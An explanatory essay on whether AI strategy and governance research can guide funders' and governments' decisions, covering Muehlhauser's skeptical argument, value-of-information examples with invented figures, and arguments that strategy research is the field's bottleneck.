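# Can AI strategy research guide action, and when is other work better?

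## What AI strategy research is and how it is meant to change decisions

AI strategy research is the study of which high-level goals and plans governments, companies and funders should adopt so that advanced AI turns out well. Its questions include how soon AI systems might do most work as well as people, which dangers deserve attention first, and whether anyone should try to slow development. It is part of AI governance, the wider field concerned with the laws, norms and institutions that shape AI, and employers often advertise strategy jobs as governance jobs. Two related fields, technical work and direct policy work, mostly take a goal as given and pursue it. Technical work is research and engineering on the safety, testing and security of AI systems. Direct policy work is drafting, advocating, negotiating and carrying out rules, inside or outside government.

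People in the field disagree about what strategy research can deliver. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser cautioned in 2021 that strategy research is very hard to do well enough that people can act on it. Yet according to a career guide that the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals wrote around 2022, grantmakers and policy professionals say the lack of good answers is one of the main things holding them back.

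### The kinds of strategy research

No single method settles whether slower AI progress would lower the risk of a catastrophe. AI Safety Fundamentals sorts strategy research roughly from the empirical to the conceptual, and each kind addresses a different part of the question.

Monitoring is the study of what is happening now. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, mapped the supply chain for advanced semiconductors, showing which firms and countries make the chips, the machines and the materials. Anyone who wants to slow AI by restricting hardware needs such a map to know whom the restriction would affect. Historical researchers look for precedents, as Forethought, a research group in Oxford, did in January 2026 with a case study of the UN Charter. On the question of pace, a historian might study how often states have held back from a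 technology that promised them a military advantage, and what made them do so.

Feasibility research examines whether a proposal could work technically, legally or politically. One example is the study of whether AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to release products more slowly closely resembles a cartel. Technical forecasting tries to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when, including "timelines" (the date at which some level of ability arrives) and "takeoff speeds" (how fast abilities grow around that point). A six-month delay is a quarter of the remaining time if the decisive systems are two years away, but it may not be worth the loss of political goodwill if they are thirty years away.

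Researchers who study late-stage scenarios suppose that major advances are about to arrive and ask what people should do then. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes a version that the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky named "nearcasting", in which researchers answer strategic questions as if the key events took place in a world otherwise much like today's. The real world will surely differ, but the assumption makes the questions more specific. For example, a researcher can ask what a company with a three-month lead over its rivals should do with that time, instead of asking in general whether more time is good.

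All of this feeds into planning. Stein-Perlman divides planning into steps: identify the actors one might influence, list what they could do, work out which of those actions would be good, look at the actors' incentives, and then find a way to get them to act better. Because the future is uncertain, he prefers, where possible, a "playbook" that assigns a plan to each set of observations about the world. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote something close to a playbook, with different strategies against misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend) for different levels of political will.

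Macrostrategy, the most abstract kind, is the search for large considerations and priorities that everyone may have missed. One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make it easy to devastate civilisation unless the world first becomes much better at prevention. A macrostrategist studying the pace of AI might ask whether the usual framing leaves out other dangers that a longer wait would prolong, or the interests of AI systems themselves. The word is also used more broadly. MATS's *Forethought*, a description of a research training programme, applies it to any strategic question about how the transition to advanced AI will happen and how to prepare for it, which would include much of the forecasting and planning above.

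Even a narrow question, such as how many chips a given country can make, belongs to strategy research if the answer bears on which goals are worth having. In his literature review *Advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas groups such work by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies options, or recommends what people should do. Most of the examples above clarify the problem, so someone can do a lot of sound strategy research without recommending anything.

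### Intermediate goals, sign and tractability

"Reduce the risk from AI" is too vague to guide action, while "pass this bill" is useful advice only once someone has decided what the bill should achieve. Intermediate goals fall between the two. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, defines them as aims more specific and actionable than reducing some broad class of extreme AI risk, but less so than a particular intervention. Examples include "slow the spread of advanced chips" and "slow down the most advanced AI development". Strategic clarity means knowing which of these goals are worth pursuing and which do harm. As one attempt to improve that clarity, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable.

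The goal of slowing AI development shows why clarity is hard to reach. A delay gives researchers time to make systems safer and governments time to understand them and pass laws. But Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that safety advocates would mostly slow the United States, and less careful people elsewhere would then decide how AI develops. Safety research might also slow down, because much of it needs the newest systems to study. And if a pause stops large training runs while chip factories keep working, the first developers to resume could make a sudden jump using the hardware built in the meantime.

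In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three "security factors", alongside progress in safety and the evaluation of risk. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) This seems right, because a delay does little good if nobody uses it to make systems safer or to find out how dangerous they are. According to the essay *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, slowing down has become far more popular among people concerned with AI risk since Grace wrote in 2022. A funder can learn something from this popularity about a campaign's prospects, but rather little about whether its success would help.

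What the disagreement concerns is the sign of the goal: whether its overall effect is good or bad, whatever its size. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a campaign for a slowdown has a 60 per cent chance of bringing about a broad, well-enforced one, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Suppose it otherwise brings about a leaky one, which holds back only the careful developers and raises the risk by 4 points. The expected reduction in risk is then

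0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 percentage points.

The campaign will more likely than not do good, but the possible harm is large enough that its expected effect is negative. A funder who knows only this should not fund it.

If a study could reveal in advance which slowdown the campaign would produce, the funder would pay for the campaign only in the good case, and could expect a reduction of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points instead of nothing. This 1.2-point gain is the study's value of information, meaning how much better the decision should turn out because of the research. Real studies are less certain, and many would not change the decision. With these figures, the campaign is worth funding only if the chance of a broad slowdown is above two in three. A careful study that raised the estimate from 60 to 64 per cent would add to knowledge but have no value for this choice, because the funder would still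 turn the campaign down. Research is action-guiding when it is good enough to change a decision maker's actions for the better.

Tractability is how much progress one more unit of effort brings. In this example, it applies both to slowing AI and to finding out whether a slowdown would help. How tractable slowing AI is depends on how governments and companies respond to pressure. A funder may see an easy way to slow AI but have no good way to learn whether to use it, or may be confident that a slowdown would help but see no way to bring one about. AI Safety Fundamentals judges strategy research "a little tractable" because there had been several successes even though very few people had tried it.

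### From confusion to decision

In 2022 Sam Clarke described a chain from research to action, which AI Safety Fundamentals retells in simplified form. Strategy researchers work out high-level goals, and "tactics" researchers look for plans to achieve them. Policy developers turn the goals into detailed proposals. Advocates persuade decision makers to adopt the proposals, and officials or company staff carry them out.

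In the case of an AI slowdown, strategy researchers might first conclude that governments should be able to halt the most dangerous training runs. Policy developers would then propose a licence for runs above a certain amount of computing power, name an agency to issue it and write the exemptions. Advocates would choose which legislators to approach, and when. If the law passed, inspectors would have to find the data centres and check what goes on inside. A similar sequence within companies can end in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards apply at which AI capabilities.

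Information also flows backward. Inspectors may discover that a developer can stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones, and the policy developers then have to redraft. Advocates may learn that ministers will accept a duty to report large runs but not licensing. This matters to strategy researchers too, because the goal that looked best when everything seemed possible may not be the best of those a government would adopt. It can even change whether a slowdown looks helpful or harmful, if the only slowdown available is a leaky one. Strategists who never hear from officials therefore lack some of the evidence they need.

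Finding a correct answer, persuading someone of it, and changing what that person does are separate achievements that are easy to confuse. A researcher might establish that a slowdown would raise the risk but convince nobody. An official might agree with the study but have no power to act on it, or might have already made the same decision for other reasons.

Research can also persuade people and change what they do when its conclusions are wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide by Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent global famine. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, and many Indian states made water, ration cards or medical care conditional on sterilisation. The fears proved wildly exaggerated, and the measures often did great harm. How much Ehrlich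 contributed to this is a separate question, because India had run a national family planning programme since 1952. That is a question about counterfactual influence, the difference a piece of work made compared with what would have happened without it.

Some research groups now treat getting their findings acted on as part of their work. Forethought's funding appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, lists among the group's activities both research on neglected questions and finding and empowering particular people to act on the results.

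### Who does the work

Few people work on AI strategy. Around 2022, an unnamed expert cited by AI Safety Fundamentals estimated that "fewer than 20" people worked full-time on big-picture AI strategy across all organisations with more than one member. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 400 people (plausibly 200 to 1,000) worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe. Three quarters of them did technical research, leaving roughly 100 for strategy research, other governance research and advocacy together.

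By April 2026, 80,000 Hours spoke of "only dozens of people" doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. The field has probably grown, but these figures don't show by how much, because the earlier one left out people working alone, while 80,000 Hours uses "macrostrategy" broadly and includes scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. Forethought's mid-2026 job advertisement, *Operations Associate / Manager*, gives a firmer number for a single organisation, a staff of 15 including operations.

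The institutions doing this research have also changed. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom and others did much of the early work, closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, published a research agenda that year and has since closed too. 80,000 Hours considers Forethought, which started work in 2024 and launched publicly in 2025, the clearest current example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Most other strategy research happens in organisations that also do other work. Redwood Research publishes some alongside its technical work, the think tank Rethink Priorities has a new AI strategy team that had published nothing by April 2026, and a few AI companies employ people to do it.

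Funders do some AI strategy work themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes how the author's colleagues at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new project start. Its examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies and better technology for verifying agreements. The foundation expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner alone. When its staff settle on a goal, they don't need an advocate to persuade someone else to act on it, because they largely decide how the money is spent. Forethought planned to pilot a similar incubation programme in 2026 for people who would found projects based on its research.

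## The argument that the research is too hard to guide action

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021) explains why Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good ways to spend its money for AI governance as quickly as it wanted. The reasons amount to an argument against expecting much guidance from strategy research, at least for some years. Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's work in this area, where it had made grants since about 2015. He was writing for longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do today, and his subject was "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

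### Three bottlenecks

One bottleneck Muehlhauser described was a shortage of people. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of them had the skills and interests that AI governance needs. Most of his grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share that outlook. A foundation can pay a chip analyst to pursue a useful goal whatever the analyst thinks about the far future, but it has to know which goals are useful. The second bottleneck was that the foundation mostly lacked this knowledge.

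Research might supply that knowledge, but he also found it hard to commission. Someone who studies AI for other reasons will usually approach a question in a way that leaves out what a longtermist needs to know, and in a minority of cases the research could spread dangerous information. So he had too few longtermists to work out the goals and could not easily define projects that would let others do it.

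Muehlhauser had tried to clear up the confusion by spending hundreds of hours over a few years discussing possible goals with other "veterans" of the field, but they agreed on very little. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be safer, whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with roughly current methods, and how a catastrophe would most likely come about. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because more veterans now held more views. He did not require a consensus before making a grant, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the evidence could not easily settle the questions. He thought the same funder's work on pandemics suffered less from this problem.

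Such confusion includes doubt about whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm, which can stop a funder from making a grant even when the expected effect is positive. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in late 2020, gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, worth 40 units on average. A further 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm halves that to 20, which may be too little for a foundation that only makes grants above some level of benefit per dollar. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals it considered worth pursuing, because its expectations kept changing.

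Muehlhauser advised most readers to prepare for a time when the goals would be clearer. They could learn what they were good at, develop useful skills, and build credibility through years of service in a government or a company. He expected the most important decisions to fall within an "AI crunch time". He guessed that this period would begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century, and would most likely last 2 to 15 years. People who had already earned trust inside the relevant institutions could then put good ideas into practice. Years of preparation are worth much less if the crunch time begins close to 2025.

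He wrote that, in most cases, people should do strategy research only after studying many of the relevant subjects, talking at length with veterans, and working in a key part of government or a leading AI company, ideally both. People without this background could answer narrow questions that someone closer to the decisions had identified as useful. He conceded that some research had helped a little, naming forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's studies of the semiconductor supply chain, and the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. He called his advice tentative and thought major breakthroughs on the bottlenecks were possible within a few years.

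### Why the conditions are hard to meet

Muehlhauser mainly argues that researchers will find it very hard to produce strategy work that is probably right, persuades other people, and is broad enough to guide action. Research can fail each of these conditions for a different reason.

Being correct is hard because researchers have little evidence and almost no feedback. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), Muehlhauser discussed reports that try to answer a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive, with a numerical best guess. The writer of such a report has to model many phenomena with very little hard evidence about any of them. Many of the questions also require forecasts decades ahead, and Muehlhauser doubted that anyone could make those successfully.

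He also called such questions "wicked". Holden Karnofsky, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, uses that word for problems so vaguely defined that the person working on them has no clear goal and cannot tell when the work is done. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky gives an example from his early work at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded in 2007, though he reconstructed the episode from memory and warns that it is probably not literally accurate. After choosing a top charity, he started writing a page to explain what the recommendation meant. He began by claiming to have found the charity that saved the most lives per dollar, and saw at once that this was false. In fact, GiveWell had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, examined 12 finalists and made a largely arbitrary choice, which seemed hardly worth publishing.

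Karnofsky then looked for a claim in between, that the top charities were the ones with demonstrated results. To defend it, he had to check the websites of the 48 organisations that had not replied, which he expected to take eight hours. More than two weeks later, he was a third of the way through the list and deep in studies of wells and iron supplements. He was still deciding what the question was while trying to answer it, so he could not tell whether the extra reading was necessary or wasted.

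The recommendations he finally published were, in his own judgement, "actually pretty bad". A few years later GiveWell had an entirely different set of top charities and had changed almost all of its methods. It could improve because it repeated the exercise, saw how donors reacted and looked at new evidence from charities. A researcher who asks whether governments should slow AI gets much less help of this kind, because the transition to advanced AI will probably happen only once and nobody will be able to observe how the other policy would have turned out.

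Even a correct study has to convince someone, and readers can't easily check the reasoning in AI strategy research. Muehlhauser told a commenter on his 2021 post that people had done a fair amount of unpublished work on which goals to pursue, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. This is discouraging, although keeping the work private must have made it harder for outsiders to examine and improve.

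A full published argument can also be too long for a busy official to read. By Muehlhauser's count, Open Philanthropy's main reports on when transformative AI might arrive came to about 1,185 pages. A summary leaves out most of what might have answered the official's doubts. Specialists have similar trouble. *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), an essay on long-term AI governance, describes a field where many researchers don't know what their colleagues are working on or which assumptions lie behind their choices. Karnofsky complains that he had no established standards to meet and no natural peer reviewers. He often suspected that his work contained too much guesswork to change anyone's mind.

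Karnofsky's practical answer was to aim for something less than proof. *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* suggests asking how many hours a critic would need to show that a conclusion is badly wrong, or much less certain than its author claims. GiveWell became much better at retaining donors once its staff could give satisfying answers to an hour of questions. By then, he estimates, a fairly smart outsider would have needed at least ten hours to find a serious flaw. This is a sensible target for earning a reader's trust, but it is weaker as a test of truth, particularly for questions about future AI, where a critic may fail to refute a wrong answer because there is nothing to check it against.

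Thoroughness matters because whether a goal is good can depend on many factors, and Muehlhauser thought that researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. For example, in 2022 he weakly favoured policies that strengthen American AI, such as subsidies for chip factories and research. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they seemed likely to make advanced AI arrive sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again (Muehlhauser 2023, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*). Someone who had acted on his 2022 view would have spent money on a goal that he soon thought harmful, even if the earlier analysis contained no mistakes.

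In a note to his 2022 post, Muehlhauser wrote that one-off papers of fewer than 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding. He thought even good ones cannot be deep enough to persuade people or support later research. He learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work, such as Saif Khan's series of papers on the semiconductor supply chain and the options for export controls. After five papers, Muehlhauser could not tell whether Khan was making strategic progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the key premises and possible objections, and had built a robust though still uncertain case for particular policies.

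A commenter found the remark odd. The commenter said that Khan's earlier papers were mostly short, and that research normally advances through small contributions that other people criticise and combine. Publishing the pieces one at a time, the commenter added, also shows which ideas deserve a long report. Muehlhauser agreed that progress could be incremental, but he thought this almost never works when different authors build on one another's minimal papers, because they lack the context and unwritten knowledge that a single author or team carries from one paper to the next.

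His reply keeps the main idea but drops most of the emphasis on page counts. He values sustained work by the same people, whether it appears as ten short papers or one long report. His list of successful investigations includes Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, which by his count runs to about 90 pages. The commenter's point about criticism still holds, since a team that works for two years without outsiders challenging its assumptions may become thorough about the wrong things. Khan worked continuously but published as he went, so other people could look for errors.

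### What an unreliable study is worth

The slowdown example in the previous section supposed a study that could not be wrong. The case is different for a study that makes mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a goal has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −80. Funding it blindly is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28.

Perfect knowledge would raise this to 0.6 × 100 = 60, a gain of 32, which is more than the goal's original value of 28.

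Now suppose the study reaches the right verdict 60 per cent of the time, whether the goal is good or bad. Among 100 such goals, 60 good and 40 bad, it would rate 24 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones as bad. Half of the goals rated bad are therefore good, and funding one of these 48 goals is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. Although the study provides accurate information about the odds, a sensible funder would pay for the goal after either verdict, so the study adds nothing to the decision.

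At 70 per cent accuracy, the study condemns 18 of the good goals and 28 of the bad ones. Funding all 46 would be worth 18 × 100 − 28 × 80 = −440. By refusing them, the funder saves 440 across the 100 goals, or 4.4 per goal. To find the point where a study starts to be useful, let q be its accuracy and set the good it would wrongly block equal to the harm it would rightly prevent:

60 × (1 − q) × 100 = 40 × q × 80, so q = 6,000 / 9,200, or about 65 per cent.

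| Accuracy of the study | Value of funding after a negative verdict | Gain if the funder weighs the verdict sensibly | Gain if the funder always obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +28 | 0 | −14 |
| 60% | +10 | 0 | −4.8 |
| 70% | −9.6 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| 80% | −30.9 | +13.6 | +13.6 |
| 100% | −80 | +32 | +32 |

The gain from a study is multiplied by the chance that the funder follows it. If the funder follows the 70 per cent study only three times in ten, and otherwise pays regardless, the gain shrinks to 0.3 × 4.4, or about 1.3, before subtracting the cost of the study. Persuasion helps only when the study is accurate enough, and the funder does better to ignore a study below the threshold. For example, a study no better than a coin flip rejects half of all goals, good and bad alike, so a funder who trusts it completely keeps only half of the original 28 and loses 14.

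Even when a researcher handles each part of a question competently, a lack of thoroughness can leave the overall answer too unreliable to change a funder's decision. Suppose the verdict depends on five separate questions, the researcher answers each correctly nine times in ten, and one mistake is enough to reverse the result. All five answers will then be right only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the time. This is a pessimistic case, because in practice some errors would cancel out and others would not matter.

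The threshold of 65 per cent depends on the chosen figures, including the assumption that refusing the goal is worth nothing. In practice, a foundation that refuses a grant can spend the money on something else. Suppose the best alternative is worth 20. The funder would still choose the goal at the start, because 28 is more than 20. But after a negative verdict from the 60 per cent study, the goal is worth only 10, and the funder should switch. Switching gains 10 in 48 cases out of 100, so the study, which was worthless before, is now worth 4.8. Weak evidence can be valuable when a decision is close, and a funder as unsure as Muehlhauser was in 2021 probably faces many close decisions.

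### What changed after 2021

In April 2023, within two years of writing that useful goals were hard to identify, Muehlhauser recalled that view, said much had changed since, and offered twelve ideas for American policy. He proposed that the government control exports of the most capable AI models, track advanced chips, license large chip clusters and the development of the most capable models, and set stricter security and testing rules for those models' developers. He also proposed security features on chips, incident reporting, developer liability for harm, and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. The remaining ideas were public funding for some kinds of safety and security research and a narrow antitrust exemption for companies that collaborate on safety.

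He warned that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could turn out to do harm, and that none was detailed enough to put into practice immediately. The post gave little of his reasoning and was not meant to convince anyone. He published it because recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for such ideas. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, and said the opinions were his own.

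The list was neither thorough nor convincing by the standard he had set in 2021, and he did not claim that it was. He seems to have decided that tentative guesses were worth sharing before anyone had met the three conditions. This is reasonable when other people are about to make policy anyway. His choice suggests that the conditions describe research that could settle a question, and that a decision maker with a deadline may have to use less conclusive research.

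Muehlhauser also changed his view of what was in short supply. In a later forum post (lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*), written while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He still described the evidence about the dangers and their remedies as unclear. He thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, on things like company safety policies and chip export controls. This is his impression of the history, but it fits his earlier advice about building skills and credibility.

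By 2026 he was describing another shortage. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet the opportunities. This problem is very different from a foundation not knowing what to fund. But grantmakers who vet projects still have to judge whether the projects' goals are good, so they may still face some of the old difficulty.

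Caleb Watney has since taken over most of Muehlhauser's American policy work at the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he worries that people picture the arrival of transformative AI as a single moment and so look for a single solution, such as a treaty or a landmark law. If many smaller decisions matter more, a researcher can help with one of them without first answering the largest questions. Muehlhauser's conditions would still apply, but the question would be smaller, with fewer factors to study, and people could sometimes observe the result of one decision before making the next.

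### How much the argument rules out

Muehlhauser's argument is strongest against short, one-off attempts by newcomers to settle very broad questions. A newcomer is likely to miss important factors and has little standing with readers. Khan's papers show that the argument does not extend to everything called strategy research. He studied a bounded industry with firms, machines and trade flows that others could check, and he stayed with it long enough to deal with the main objections. Muehlhauser counted this as progress, and in 2022 he also gave advice on how to investigate the broad questions, starting with "Be bold!"

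Experience alone does not remove the problem. In his hundreds of hours of discussion, even the most experienced people he could find disagreed. Working in a government or an AI company can teach a researcher which options are realistic, and this should prevent some useless recommendations, but it gives no special knowledge of systems that do not exist yet. For a question such as whether faster progress is safer, the lack of evidence seems to matter more than the researcher's background.

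The need to convince others also depends on who makes the decision. Muehlhauser's 2017 report on which animals might be conscious was about 485 pages long and addressed a question at least as murky as most in AI strategy. According to *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, the report helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to help fish. The researcher worked for the funder, so the report had to persuade only a few colleagues who had time for it and knew how he worked. This shows that a broad and uncertain investigation can change what a foundation does, even if it would not move a legislature. It does not prove that the foundation's decision was right.

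The argument rests on less evidence than confident later retellings might suggest. In a long comment under the 2021 post, someone who had helped governments make long-term decisions said they believed that almost nobody had seriously tried to set intermediate goals for AI. If so, the few failures so far are much weaker evidence that the problem is too hard than hundreds would be. Forestry, technology policy and risk management have established methods for setting such goals, such as listing the possible goals, writing scenarios, testing the assumptions in a plan and running tabletop exercises. The commenter had seen very little of this in AI governance, and several research organisations had told them that nobody was doing it.

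Muehlhauser agreed that not much of this work was going on, and pointed to the unpublished attempts that had failed to persuade. Neither of them could give a count, so it's unclear from their exchange how much of the poor record is due to difficulty and how much to neglect. Trying to break a tangled question into parts that specialists can answer, which some in the field call disentanglement research, might show which it is, and would be fairly cheap by a large foundation's standards.

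The commenter also suggested that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when the time comes, a goal that seemed easy to agree on. One step towards this goal would be clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even about goals of this type, but he added that people sometimes objected only that such goals would not be important or decisive, not that they would do harm. This kind of disagreement is much easier for a funder to deal with. If the worst outcome of a goal is 0 instead of −80, a mistaken grant only wastes money, so the funder can act on a study that would be far too unreliable to justify a campaign to slow AI.

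## The case that strategy research is the bottleneck

Muehlhauser was cautious because there were few clear goals, but other people concluded from the same shortage that strategy research needs many more researchers. If funders and governments cannot tell which goals do good, a sound answer to even one large question could change what hundreds of people work on and how they spend billions of dollars. Few people are looking for such answers, so some may still be fairly easy to find. The argument has gone through several versions since 2017. Early proponents wanted most people in policy to wait for the researchers, while recent ones want only some people to do this research alongside everyone else's work.

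### Disentanglement research

Carrick Flynn recruited researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He thought the most important questions about advanced AI were so entangled and poorly defined that specialists could not yet start on them. He used "disentanglement research" to mean separating such questions and clarifying their concepts in a field that has no agreed methods.

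His colleague Ben Garfinkel gave the example of asking how AI might develop and how the policy implications would differ. Abilities might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or jump from roughly present levels to systems better than people at nearly everything. Writers who pictured different scenarios had found it hard even to explain them to one another, because terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) were so vague. A good classification of scenarios would let a researcher say that a policy helps in two of them but not in a third. Economists and lawyers could then study the policy without first settling what "AGI" means.

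This is the multiplier argument in its original form. Flynn expected each advance to create work for dozens or hundreds of other people, much as carpenters can start on a house's frame once the foundation is finished. Until those advances came, he thought most policy work had to wait. He could not say whether intellectual property law for AI should be tighter or looser, or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. Mistakes would be hard to undo, because campaigners who have just won a law cannot easily get the opposite law passed. His few exceptions included funding safety research and avoiding arms races. In the meantime, he advised most talented people to build up skills and influence, much as Muehlhauser later did.

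In the comments under the post, a reader who claimed an inside view of policymaking raised two objections. The first was that waiting would not keep policy on hold, since less careful people would go ahead and gain influence by doing so. China had released a national AI plan a few months earlier. The second was that early, reversible mistakes teach people things they would otherwise learn later and with more harm. The reader admitted that nobody may know in advance which mistakes are reversible, and suggested studying that. Such a study would itself be strategy research, though somebody could start it immediately by looking at how past laws became entrenched.

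Another commenter doubted that anyone can work out how complex institutions behave by theorising about them. If ten clever outsiders drew up neat hypotheses about the medical establishment, the commenter argued, someone with years of experience in it could refute them in minutes. Future strategists should therefore spend time working in governments and companies, even on less important issues. Flynn had already asked for people with high-level experience in policy, diplomacy and defence, so the disagreement was partly about emphasis. Strategists need far more knowledge of ministries to judge whether one would enforce a licensing law than to classify the ways AI might develop.

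Flynn acknowledged that disentanglement research is hard. He had tried it and failed, and the only way he knew to predict who would be good at it was a record of having done it well. His post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without an explanation, so it shows only what a well-placed recruiter believed in 2017.

### When a field should stop strategising

By 2019 other proponents had extended the argument to all existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They placed strategy research below research on values, which asks what is worth wanting, and above research on tactics. They suggested that progress at each level follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because the concepts are confused and the level above is unsettled. It speeds up once each good piece of work raises several new answerable questions. It slows again when researchers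 have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and an additional researcher then does more good one level down.

The proponents thought that work on existential risk was still near the bottom of the curve for strategy. People in the field broadly agreed on the goal but knew little about which actions would serve it. The model concerns where the next researcher should go, so it doesn't imply that everyone else should stop what they are doing. Some people should already work on tactics and even on carrying out plans, partly because their experience can clear up strategic questions. The proponents said their advice would be wrong if a catastrophe came too soon for the research to help, or if existing knowledge was already good enough but too few people were willing and able to use it.

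They claimed that strategy research is less likely than direct action to do harm, because its recommendations are general and other people have time to catch errors before anyone acts. This is plausible, but it is in tension with the multiplier argument, because a conclusion that quickly redirects many funders leaves little time to catch its errors.

One critic answered that little useful strategy research remained to be done without input from tactics or data. Researchers had already put considerable resources into it, and if more of it were very valuable, they should have produced more specific results in the previous five years. The critic preferred "easy wins" such as better data on AI spending, a list of milestones for forecasters, or interviews with American officials about their understanding of the technology. In the critic's view, the thinking that reduces strategic uncertainty is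 more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton working out mechanics.

The proponents replied that such executives rely on a lot of research by employees and consultants. They added that companies can tell from their profits whether a plan is working, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe have no similar signal. They accepted that strategy research needs some tactics and data, but thought a small amount could help a lot. They also withdrew part of their warning against engaging with institutions early, which brought the two sides close together on learning from the inside. They thought working inside a government and watching how it operates was valuable and fairly safe, and worried only about attempts to change it without enough understanding.

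The critic pointed out that the proponents could settle the rest by delivering valuable results within a few years. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on such questions, later published a collection of "crucial questions for longtermists", meant partly as a research agenda and partly as a structured reading list. Such a collection fits the early stage of the S-curve and may well help newcomers, but it is not the kind of finding the critic had asked for.

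### What one answer could redirect

Holden Karnofsky made the multiplier argument most concretely in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). One of his questions was how hard advanced AI will be to align. If researchers had good arguments that alignment will be very hard, funders could pay to spread those arguments and to promote cooperation between countries and companies. If they had good arguments that it will be manageable, funders could instead speed up the countries and companies most likely to act wisely. These courses are nearly opposite, and he thought either could absorb a huge amount of money and talent.

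Other answers would make new projects possible. Funders might offer a $1 billion prize for a breakthrough in alignment, but somebody has to work out which result would deserve it. If a researcher could specify experiments that would reveal how hard alignment is, funders could pay for them, or ask forecasters to predict the results of those that need more capable models. Investment advice could also matter. Funders concerned with the long-run future collectively held tens of billions of dollars, so earning one extra percentage point a year would be worth more than $1 billion over a decade.

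Advice that cost those funders a percentage point a year would lose them as much as an equal improvement would gain them. A large multiplier therefore makes accuracy more important, and it doesn't help a study that falls below the threshold calculated in the previous section.

Karnofsky also considered the questions badly neglected. AI Safety Fundamentals cited an unnamed expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people worked on AI strategy full-time, and that expert seems to be Karnofsky. He expected few well-targeted ways to use money or political connections until the research advanced, but he still thought both were worth building up.

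Perhaps few people work on these questions because most who try get nowhere. If so, the neglect is a reason for caution rather than an opportunity. Karnofsky agreed that the questions are extraordinarily hard and that the vast majority of people are unsuited to them, but he thought some suitable people were ruling themselves out for lack of experience. He thought a talented generalist with no background in computer science could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. That estimate probably reflects how small the field was as much as how quickly anyone can master it. Karnofsky's view is still more welcoming than that of Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy.

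He proposed a series of tests that start small and become more demanding. A person picks a question, tries to imagine spending a full day on it, and reads enough to begin. They then spend a free day working on it, and anyone who repeatedly cannot manage two hours of focused work should stop. Those who continue try to put in about 60 focused hours over four weeks, then spend several months on a rough draft. He expected most people to drop out before they had to leave a job. If many more people took these tests, the field would learn whether it lacks candidates because few can do the work or because few have tried.

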